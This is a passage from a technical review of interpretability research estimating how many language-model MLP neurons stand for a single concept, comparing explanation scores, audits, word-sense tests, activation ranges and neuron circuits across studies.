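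Finally, errors by the simulator can lower the score. Suppose an ideal reader could predict a neuron's activations exactly from its explanation, but the simulator adds unrelated errors with as much variance as the activations themselves. The score is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the neuron misses the threshold of 0.8 even though the explanation is perfect. Explanations also rarely specify how strongly a neuron will fire on each example, which lowers the score of a neuron that responds to one concept at very different strengths.

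Such errors can raise a score as well as lower it. Lee and colleagues took neurons with published scores above 0.35 and had GPT-4 explain them again with the original prompt. With GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the new explanations scored only 0.23 on average. The weaker simulator probably accounts for part of the drop, since random neurons scored 0.12 in this test and 0.15 in OpenAI's. But if the selected neurons' scores had also fallen by a fifth, they would still have averaged at least 0.28. Some of the published scores were probably too high by chance, and the same could be true of some scores above 0.8.

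### How a neuron with two meanings can score 0.97

The average score is a poor guide to how many neurons have one meaning, because a neuron can score badly for many reasons. Counting only the top-scoring neurons seems safer, but half the excerpts used to score each neuron are the ones that activate it most strongly. Human readers had already found that weaker excerpts can show a second meaning that is missing from the strongest ones.

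Take the earlier invented neuron that fires at a strength of 10 on words for musical instruments and 3 on legal citations. Let instruments make up 0.1% of all tokens and citations 1%, and suppose the simulator follows the explanation "musical instruments" perfectly. These are the scores on two kinds of text:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| A very large random sample | 0.73 |
| Five excerpts with one instrument each, and five random excerpts with three citation tokens in total | 0.97 |

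On the second sample, the neuron would be among the best explained in the whole model, because that sample contains far too many instruments. In ordinary text, most of the neuron's firings are on citations. The score on random text is still as high as 0.73 because a few strong firings count for more than many weak ones.

An explanation can also be too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4 will wrongly predict that it fires on "2001", but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the sample. If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that five random excerpts include it is about 0.5%.

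Anyone could score the explanations again over a wider range of activations than this sample covers. For each neuron, OpenAI released random excerpts and excerpts from several levels of activation, along with the strongest ones.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations more strictly. They picked 300 at random from the 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they checked whether the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and whether it fires on anything else.

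For the first question, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

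On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations (recall), and 50% of the examples on which they fired fitted the explanation (precision). Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, call the first measure precision and the second recall, the reverse of standard usage. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons.

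Among these 300 neurons, the explanation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help tell good explanations from bad ones. The scores ranged only from 0.8 to just under 1, which would weaken any correlation, but an explanation that scored 0.95 was still no more likely to be good than one that scored 0.82.

The errors were of several kinds:

| Explanation | What the audit found | Likely reading |
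|---|---|---|
| Small or minor changes | Fires about as strongly on big or major changes | One broader concept |
| Days of the week | Also fires on "Google" or "Facebook" after "on", and tends to miss days without "on" before them | Arguably one grammatical pattern |
| Most explanations with false firings | Fires on unrelated inputs that form coherent groups of their own | Several concepts |

The researchers read through 100 explanations with false firings and found at least six in which the neuron responded to the opposite of the stated concept. Such a neuron can still stand for one thing, just as the neuron for paper titles could stand for headings. But most false firings were on inputs with no clear relation to the explanation, as we would expect from polysemantic neurons.

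With a mean precision of 0.50, at most 56% of the neurons can have a precision of 0.9 or higher, and reaching 56% would require all the others to have a precision of zero. This gives a rough upper limit of about 940 of the 1,700 neurons, or 0.31% of all neurons in the model. The real number is presumably much lower, though this count excludes single-concept neurons whose explanations scored below 0.8.

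This limit may not be exact, for two reasons. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, so a very weak activation on an unrelated word counted as an error just as a strong one did. They also built the test sentences instead of sampling text in its natural proportions, so a precision of 0.50 on these sentences could correspond to a higher or lower precision in ordinary text, as with the invented weather neuron.

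The researchers also used linear probes to test whether several neurons with similar explanations did better than one. The F1 score was 0.60 with one neuron and 0.73 with 16, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. So most of the improvement came from using more neurons, regardless of their explanations.

### Swapping a neuron's activation between two sentences

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way their explanations imply. For example, the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", save the activations of the neurons under test, and insert those activations while the model processes the first prompt. If the neurons hold the year, the answer should change to 2001.

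They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, places, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. Concepts of this kind cover about 80,000 of the explanations, or 27%. For each task they ranked the neurons in three ways: by their explanation scores, by how well their activations followed the concept in the test sentences, and at random. They then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to 100%.

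Neurons picked by explanation score changed the answers about as often as random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there the explanations did much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations followed the concept. In the first layer, the 1,280 neurons (20%) that followed the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

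This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a model by looking up a neuron's explanation, but I don't think it is much evidence about whether neurons have single meanings. A perfect neuron for "numbers" would fire equally on 2000 and on 2023, so swapping its activation between two prompts that both contain a number would change nothing, and the neuron would fail the test. To pass, it would have to carry information about which number was present. A neuron that works only as part of a larger circuit could fail too.

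### Transluce's descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tried to improve the explainer and the simulator. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its MLPs are gated, so they produced separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron activates positively on the East Coast of the United States and similar phrases, and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

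They used a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. Instead of listing a number after each token, they marked the strongly activating tokens within the text. The main change was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best one, a method known as best-of-k sampling. These are the five candidates they show for one neuron in the last layer:

| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
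|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with capital letters such as "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

A single candidate explanation picked at random would score 0.25 on average, which would make the neuron look unexplainable. Low scores in the OpenAI study could be partly due to poor explanations picked by chance.

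Scoring so many candidates with GPT-4 would have cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a small simulator that predicts a neuron's activations directly from its description and a text. They trained the first version on unselected descriptions, used it to select the best ones, and trained a second version on those. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper relative of GPT-4, on the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, then used it to write 25 candidates for every neuron in the model being studied. The whole process cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

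To compare the results with human work, one of the authors described 100 random neurons. He or she spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each, could see the simulator's scores, and tried about three descriptions per neuron. The researchers then scored both sets on new text:

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 70B with a prompt | 0.38 | 0.34 |

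The automated descriptions scored higher than the human ones with both simulators, though the human had only three attempts and the machine had 25. The difference between the rows matters more for counting single-concept neurons, because changing the simulator changed the average score by 0.23 even though the neurons and descriptions stayed the same. A threshold of 0.8 therefore means something different in every study, and comparing OpenAI's average of 0.15 with Transluce's 0.61 doesn't show that Llama's neurons are cleaner than GPT-2's.

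Transluce also used a different sample of text, scoring each description on 20 of the strongest excerpts and five random ones, so 80% of the text came from the top of the neuron's range. The researchers say their descriptions don't represent the neuron's full behaviour. They also warn that the fine-tuned simulator may have learned patterns that a person wouldn't infer from the description. For example, it might have learned that neurons in general often fire on names and rarely on "the", which would raise the score of any description.

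The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas in GPT-2 XL scores kept falling with depth. In layers 14 to 18 and in layers 30 and 31, the distribution of scores had two peaks. These peaks show that a short description fits the strongest activations of some neurons much better than those of others, but not that the higher-scoring neurons each stand for a single concept. Transluce's own tool for exploring the model revealed "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

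### Several descriptions for each neuron

A method that writes one description per neuron can't show how many descriptions a neuron needs. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gave each neuron five. For each neuron, they collected 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation and used a language model to represent each excerpt as a vector. They grouped the vectors into five clusters, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described what the excerpts in each cluster had in common.

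The method always produces five descriptions, so it measures how much they differ. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between them, and a low similarity suggests that the neuron has several meanings. Kopf and colleagues applied the method to a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic". Its descriptions included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an".

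That looks like a clear case of hidden polysemanticity, but the descriptions need checking too. The researchers had a language model write text to fit each description and measured how often the neuron was more active on this text than on ordinary text. A result of 0.5 is chance:

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
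| OpenAI's single description | 0.64 | not available |
| Best of five borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | not reported |
| Average of five borrowed from other neurons | 0.52 | not reported |

The best of a neuron's five descriptions scores well, but picking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions were written for other neurons. The average description is about as good as OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL neurons and no better than chance for Llama neurons. If most of a neuron's five descriptions don't predict when it fires, they can't be evidence that it has five meanings.

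The way the method picks text may contribute to this. It ranks 512-token excerpts by the neuron's average activation, so an activation of 10 on a single token raises the average by only about 0.02. Small differences in background activity could easily outweigh that, so the clusters for neurons that detect rare words may contain few of those words.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of a neuron's strongest examples and then splits them into separate conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then revises one description per group up to five times to raise its score. The researchers studied four layers in each of three models:

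| Model | Layers, from early to late | Average number of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 5.05, 5.53, 4.70, 4.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.48, 2.49, 2.22, 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.29, 2.37, 2.26, 2.42 |

There is little sign of a trend with depth, and Kopf and colleagues found no consistent one either. Liu and colleagues don't explain the large difference between Llama and the other two models. It could come from how many conditions GPT-4o happened to write for each model.

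These averages cover only the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer, which is 1.4% of a layer in Llama. A neuron for one rare concept would almost never be in that group.

The count also goes up when GPT-4o describes one meaning in several ways. One neuron in Llama has three descriptions: the token "Rolla", cities known for their institutions, and names of towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each description includes the one before it. Another neuron has six descriptions. Five concern comments, symbols or unfinished passages in code, and the sixth concerns plus signs that mark added lines. A person might count only one or two meanings here.

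The method can also count too few meanings. The program forms a group only from two or more similar conditions, so it discards a meaning that appears only once in GPT-4o's output. The method also starts from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, so GPT-4o never receives examples of meanings that activate it less.

The method may not be able to assign a neuron just one meaning. The clustering program, HDBSCAN, doesn't produce a single cluster unless the user changes its default setting, and Liu and colleagues don't mention changing it. If they kept the default, two would be the lowest normal result, and the averages for Gemma and Qwen would be close to that minimum. They don't report how many neurons had just one meaning.

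## Three challenges to the low counts: shared words, activation ranges and circuits made of neurons

Most estimates so far are low, apart from the 35% that human raters found. Three papers from 2026 challenge either the evidence for the low estimates or the conclusion that single neurons are of little use for understanding a model.

### How much of the overlap comes from shared words

Ait Hou and Hwa, who raised the case of a neuron that fires for both kinds of "bank", argue that measures of polysemanticity often confuse several concepts with one word used in several senses. To estimate the effect, they selected 407 nouns and verbs with two unrelated senses from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have marked the sense of each word. They had between 5 and 15 sentences for each sense. They recorded a layer's MLP activations on the chosen word and compared sentences in pairs, mainly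 by the cosine similarity of the activations. There were four kinds of pair, shown here with invented examples:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" twice, both times a lender | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | "car" and "automobile" | "bank" and "horse" |

Write M_word for the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, M_meaning for pairs that share only the meaning, and M_both and M_neither for the other two. The lexical contribution ratio is

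R = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

R is positive if sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The researchers found that the two effects are roughly additive. If a shared word adds L to the similarity and a shared meaning adds S, then R = (L − S)/(L + S), and the word's share of the total, L/(L + S), is (1 + R)/2.

In GPT-2 small, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%. In Llama-2-13B, R falls from 0.91 to 0.26. Shared words mattered more than shared meanings in all nine models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

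Some of this is unavoidable, because a model starts with the same vector for a token regardless of its sense. In GPT-2 small, R is 0.71 when computed on those initial vectors alone. It is barely higher in the first MLP layer, then drops to 0.63 in the second. The simplest explanation is that the model represents the word first and gradually computes its meaning.

Researchers can reasonably decline to count a neuron that responds to every sense of "bank" as evidence of superposition, but this exception covers only a minority of apparently polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa identified "form detectors", neurons that respond reliably to a word whatever its sense, and reduced their polysemanticity scores by the amount that shared words would explain. In GPT-2 small, this reclassified 6.5% of the apparently polysemantic neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average over all layers. They call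 their correction conservative because it covers only the top 50 form detectors for each word.

Even those 50 neurons can't each be specific to one word. Listing 50 neurons for each of 407 words gives 20,350 entries, but the layer has only 3,072 neurons, so the average neuron would be a form detector for six or seven words. A neuron that responds to "match", "light" and "plant" has several meanings even if we ignore the different senses of each word.

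The low counts elsewhere also depend little on word senses. In the search for token detectors in OPT, a neuron counted as a detector for "school" regardless of what the word meant. The neuron for "prime factors" also responded to "International Covenant", which has no words in common with "prime factors".

### Few neurons distinguish between senses

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons that respond to one sense of a word and not the other. For senses A and B, they defined a neuron's sense selectivity index as

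SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / s

where μ_A and μ_B are its average activations on the two senses and s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much its activation varies within each sense. If a neuron averages 6 on financial banks and 2 on riverbanks, with a standard deviation of 1.6, its index is 2.5. They called neurons above 2 sense-selective, and neurons below 0.5 sense-blind if their activation was also above the median. The index is the statistic known as Cohen's d, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as a large effect, so 2 is a demanding threshold.

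In the 12-layer models (GPT-2 small, BERT and ELECTRA), between 0.49% and 0.88% of neurons in each layer passed. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 roughly doubled the share. The highest figure was 1.80%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

That last figure can't reflect meaning. A neuron in Pythia's first layer depends only on the current token, so it must respond identically to "bank" in both senses. It could pass the test only if the two sets of sentences contained different forms of the word, such as "bank" in one and "banks" in the other. This seems possible, since the researchers grouped words by dictionary form. The same problem may inflate the figures for the other models.

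Chance may add a little more. If activations follow a bell curve, a neuron that doesn't distinguish between the senses will exceed 2 about 0.03% of the time with ten sentences per sense, and about 1.3% of the time with five. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with shuffled sense labels, which would have measured both effects together.

On the other hand, many more than 1% of neurons might distinguish between the senses of at least one word. The researchers calculated the index one word at a time, so the percentages are presumably averages over words. In GPT-2 small, 0.75% of a layer is 23 neurons. If each of the 407 words had its own 23 neurons, the total would be about 9,400, three times as many as the layer has.

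So the figure of under 1% isn't an estimate of how many neurons stand for a single concept. A neuron that fired for all French text and nothing else would fail the test, because it wouldn't distinguish between two senses of an English word, while one that fired for money, tennis and Roman history could pass on the word "bank" by responding only to its financial sense.

Ait Hou and Hwa next trained linear probes on groups of neurons to predict which sense of a word a sentence contained. They trained each probe on all sentences but one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every sentence:

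| Neurons in the probe | Accuracy on the sense |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% |
| Random | 68.9% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% |

All three groups were about 85% accurate at identifying the word. The researchers conclude that sense-blind neurons encode the word but not its meaning.

The contrast in the table is probably exaggerated. The sense-blind neurons did worse than guessing, which can happen if the researchers chose the neurons using the same sentences on which they tested the probes. Suppose each sense has two sentences, and a neuron's activations are 1 and 3 for sense A and also 1 and 3 for sense B. Both averages are 2, so the neuron looks blind to the difference. If we leave out the sense A sentence with activation 1, the average for A becomes 3 while B's stays at 2. The left-out sentence is closer to B's average, so a classifier that picks the nearer average gets it wrong. The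 same happens for the other three sentences, so the accuracy is 0%. Similarly, choosing neurons because their averages differ would push the accuracy up.

Another experiment in the paper found a much smaller difference. On Wikipedia sentences containing 20 ambiguous words, classifiers that used the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons identified the sense 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for classifiers that used sense-blind neurons and 88.3% for those that used all neurons. Even the sense-blind neurons together carry a lot of information about meaning, which the model seems to spread thinly over many neurons.

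There is some evidence that the model uses the selective neurons. The researchers ablated 142 neurons by replacing their activations with their averages, then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. Ablating the neurons for the other sense raised it by only 0.55. Ablating random neurons lowered perplexity by up to 0.64, so only the 2.62 rise is clearly larger than the changes from random ablation.

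Correcting for shared words would therefore make neurons look somewhat less polysemantic. But the correction would count a neuron that stands for a word as standing for a single concept, even if the word has several meanings. The study found few neurons that respond strongly to one meaning of a word and not another.

### Concepts at different activation strengths

The invented neuron that fires at about 3 on legal citations and about 10 on words for musical instruments is polysemantic under the definition used so far. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, suggest that such a neuron could still count as monosemantic, because its activation level shows which of the two concepts is present.

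Some of the same researchers had proposed the underlying idea in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They assigned each concept the range μ ± τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations on that concept and τ sets the width. The ranges were most distinct for the neurons that responded most strongly to the concepts. In GPT-2, the ranges overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

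To measure the separation, Fereidouni and colleagues start with the distribution of a neuron's activations on each of k concepts. If H is the entropy of a distribution in bits, their score is

D = √[(H(average of the k distributions) − average of the k entropies) / log₂ k]

D ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. It can be 1 even if the neuron responds strongly to every concept. A layer's score is the average over its neurons.

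They scored Gemma-2-2B and sparse autoencoders trained on it, using five labelled datasets. The last column isn't from the paper. It gives the value of D for an ideal detector that is fully on for one concept and fully off for all the others:

| Dataset | Concepts | Gemma-2-2B | Sparse autoencoder (65,000 features) | Ideal detector of one concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
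| News topics | 4 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Types of name | 7 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The ideal detector scores below 1 because its activation doesn't distinguish between the concepts for which it is off. On encyclopedia topics, it would score lower than the average unit in Gemma. A unit that responded to all 14 topics, each at a separate strength, would get a perfect score. So D measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the topic, and a high value doesn't indicate that the unit stands for one concept.

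(The researchers do set D to 1 when all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. In a sparse autoencoder, whose features are often exactly zero, this could also give full marks to a feature that fired only once. They describe a minimum firing rate for a later experiment but not for these scores.)

The score also depends on the labels. If "sport" is one of only four labels, a unit that responds to both chess and doping scandals looks as monosemantic as a unit for sport. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) make this objection to label-based scores in general, and note that researchers haven't agreed on how to define or measure monosemanticity. They propose a score without labels, which checks whether the inputs that activate a feature also activate many of the same other features. They tested it on image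 and image–text models.

Neither study of activation ranges examined MLP neurons. Their "neurons", like those in the BERT study, are coordinates of a transformer block's output vector, after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. They also behave differently from the clearest MLP neurons. Within each concept, their activations in Llama-3.2-3B had an average skew near 0 and a kurtosis between 3.2 and 4.0, close to a bell curve, whereas universal neurons in GPT-2 are usually barely active and occasionally very active.

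### Whether such a neuron has one meaning

A neuron with separate ranges could have one meaning if it tracked a single quantity. For example, a neuron that tracked how commercial a text is might activate at 2 on sport, 5 on science and 8 on business, and a researcher with labels for those topics would find three ranges. One unit in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* somewhat resembles this example. In the middle of its range for science and technology, the articles were about microprocessors. At the upper end, they mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet.

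Citations and musical instruments have no such quantity in common. The label "about 3 for citations, about 10 for instruments" would describe the neuron accurately, but it is a composite like "water OR river", with a number attached to each part.

What an MLP neuron does to the rest of the model is another reason to say that it has two meanings. The neuron's output vector is fixed, so at 10 it pushes the model in the same direction as at 3, only harder. It can't promote "violin" at one strength and "plaintiff" at the other. Later layers could in principle detect that the push has a particular size, but other neurons often write in similar directions, which would blur the difference. (Negative activations are another matter, since they reverse the direction.)

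The ranges are also less reliable when one concept is much rarer than the other. Suppose activations on citations average 3, those on instruments average 10, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the two concepts are equally common, an activation of 8 has a 93% probability of coming from an instrument. If citations are 100 times as common, the probability is only 12%. Fereidouni and colleagues assume all concepts are equally common when they calculate such probabilities.

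They use those probabilities to remove a concept from the model, multiplying each activation by 1 − π, where π is the probability that the activation came from the target concept. For news topics in Gemma, this lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on the target topic and 1 point on the others. Zeroing the units most active on the target topic lowered accuracy by 28 points on that topic and 19 points on the others.

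So activation strength carries useful information that an on–off measure discards. But the method adjusts all the units in the layer at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them separates the topics well. Thousands of units that each separate the topics slightly could produce the same result.

### Tracing a behaviour through neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of how many neurons a model needs for a particular behaviour. Researchers call the units needed for a behaviour, and the connections between them, a circuit. They often build circuits from sparse-autoencoder features because they expect neurons to be too entangled, but Arora and colleagues found that neurons work about as well.

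Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers measured this preference as m, the difference between the two words' scores before the model turns them into probabilities. They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it.

To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and calculated

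faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m(none) is the preference when all the units are fixed. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit alone gives 3.6 and m(none) is 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They then did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else free. They call that result completeness, though the ideal value is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can do the job.

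Testing every set of neurons is impossible, so they scored neurons individually and kept those with the highest scores. They compared two scoring methods. One, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in ten steps from its value on a contrasting sentence, such as one with "secretary", to its value on the original sentence. It measures how sensitive m is to the neuron at each step, then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation.

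The other method, RelP, needs only one backward pass through the model. It replaces the model's nonlinear parts with simpler ones that give the same output on the given sentence. For example, SiLU(z) is z times a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as a constant. A neuron's score is its change in activation times the sensitivity of m to the neuron's activation in the simplified model.

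Gated MLPs need one more correction, because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6. Scoring each number by multiplying it by the product's sensitivity to it gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, a total of 12. RelP halves these scores so that they add up to the actual output. The researchers used the simplified model only for scoring and tested the circuits on the original.

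With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four sentence patterns. That is 0.04% of its 458,752 MLP neurons. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because a neuron counts once for each position in the sentence where it matters. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, but RelP removed this difference. Results for two Gemma models were similar.

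Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP's output instead of its hidden layer. Circuits made from coordinates of the output had to be about 100 times as large. We would expect this if the hidden layer has a privileged basis and the output doesn't.

The figure of 200 depends on the test, which holds units outside the circuit at their average. Neurons that behave the same way in every test sentence, such as those that signal that a verb is due, can therefore be left out of the circuit without harm. The circuit contains the neurons that distinguish singular from plural, rather than all the neurons the model needs to complete the sentence. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits in a harsher test that set the other units to zero.

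### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores for this question and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions, from Transluce, were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Texas and neurons that lead the model to name a capital.

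Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These results show that individual neurons can have an understandable role in a behaviour. But the 23 are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. The 12 had high scores but no specific connection with the task.

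### Few neurons per behaviour, many behaviours per neuron

A behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even if each of them also does many other things, as with the three neurons that together identified "social security".

The neurons for subject–verb agreement seem to be similar. These are Transluce's descriptions of three neurons in one of the circuits, slightly shortened:

| Neuron | Positive activation | Negative activation |
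|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, number 725 | production processes in the chemical industry | French verb forms such as "pourra" and "va" |
| Layer 26, number 3064 | verbs for actions or occurrences | counts of "sisters" |
| Layer 31, number 5187 | "There" and "Here" | the letter "G" in connection with train stations |

Some of the descriptions may be wrong, and some apparent mixtures may be of related concepts. One neuron in the circuit responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively to "podem", Portuguese for "they can", so it may represent something about plurals in both cases. But chemical production has no obvious connection with French verbs. A neuron that responds to both can still help with agreement in the test sentences, because none of them are about chemical production.

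Arithmetic also suggests that neurons must have several uses. If every behaviour needed 200 neurons of its own, Llama's 458,752 neurons would cover only about 2,300 behaviours. If the model had a million behaviours, counting each fact and each grammatical rule as one, and each used 200 neurons, the average neuron would take part in about 440 of them.

Conversely, neurons that each have a single meaning can form large circuits. If a model had a separate neuron for each of 50 sports, the circuit for a behaviour that applied to all athletes might need all 50.

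Arora and colleagues don't report how many of their circuits' neurons stand for a single concept. To find out, someone would have to record those neurons on ordinary text, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the compound-word neurons. Arora and colleagues' result counts against the view that a low share of single-concept neurons makes neurons the wrong unit for studying a model. But the circuits are still hard to read. When the researchers also traced the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

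## How the estimates vary with the test, the layer, the model size and the rarity of the concept

The published shares run from about 0.2% to 35%, and almost every one comes from a different test:

| Study | Model | What it counted | Threshold | Share of MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, *Softmax Linear Units* | Standard models, 1 to 40 layers | Neurons whose strongest firings fit one description | 80% of the firings shown | about 35% |
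| The same | Standard model, 64 layers | The same | The same | 33% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Neurons with close matches in other seeds | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 4.16% |
| The same | GPT-2 medium | The same | The same | 1.27% |
| The same | Pythia-160M | The same | The same | 1.26% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 small | The same, at the last checkpoint | Above 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4 | 2.4%, 5.7% or 11.3% |
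| Ait Hou and Hwa | GPT-2 small, BERT, ELECTRA | Neurons that separate two senses of a word | Selectivity index above 2 | 0.49–0.88% of a layer |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* | Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons selective for one of seven languages | Lowest 1% of overlap values | 0.65% |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose explanation predicts their activations | Score of at least 0.8 | 0.33%, or 0.55% by a later count |
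| Voita and colleagues | OPT-66B | Detectors of one to five tokens | 95% precision and recall | 0.23% |

### Why the figures don't contradict one another

Two of these studies would contradict each other only if they applied the same test to the same neurons and got different results. For example, a human rater would correctly say that a neuron that detected French perfectly stands for a single concept, and the same neuron would correctly fail the test for token detectors.

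Even in a single model, the three best-known figures could all be correct and leave the true share wide open. Take an invented model with 100,000 neurons. Human raters would pass 35,000 of them, 1,300 recur across seeds, and 330 have an explanation that scores at least 0.8. Here are two ways in which that could come about:

| Test | If 2,000 neurons stand for one concept | If 20,000 do |
|---|---|---|
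| Human rating | passes 1,800 of them and 33,200 others | passes 18,000 of them and 17,000 others |
| Recurrence across seeds | passes 800 of them and 500 others | passes 1,100 of them and 200 others |
| Explanation score | passes 200 of them and 130 others | passes 250 of them and 80 others |

To choose between the columns, we would need to know how often each test wrongly passes a neuron and how often it wrongly rejects one. Only Huang and colleagues' audit measured anything like the rate of wrong passes, and nobody has measured the rate of wrong rejections.

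A share is an upper bound if the test passes every single-concept neuron, and a lower bound if it passes only single-concept neurons. The 35% comes closest to an upper bound because most errors in reading top examples raise the count, though raters can also miss a subtle meaning. The figures for recurrence are neither kind of bound, because a recurring neuron can have extra meanings and a single-concept neuron can appear in only one seed. Gurnee and colleagues treat their 1–5% as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a model does. That follows only if the other 95% or more lack clear meanings, which their experiment didn't test.

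The 0.33% for GPT-2 XL isn't a bound either, because the test passes many neurons with false firings and misses neurons that GPT-4 explains badly. The 0.23% for OPT is the closest to a lower bound, since its test uses all of a neuron's firings in ordinary text. But that test still passes neurons that fired only a handful of times or that respond to five unrelated tokens. The figures for languages and word senses depend on the researchers' choice of cut-off and of languages or words, so they are neither upper nor lower bounds on the total.

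### Layers

The layers with the most single-concept neurons also change with what counts as a concept:

| Kind of neuron | Where researchers found most of them |
|---|---|
| Detectors of a single token | First two layers of GPT-2 medium; first half of OPT, the only half searched |
| Detectors of a language, topic or other context | Middle layers of Pythia |
| Neurons that promote one set of tokens | Second half of GPT-2 medium and most other models tested |
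| Neurons that suppress one set of tokens | The last few layers |
| Neurons whose strongest firings fit a short description | First few layers of GPT-2 XL; both ends of Llama 3.1 8B |

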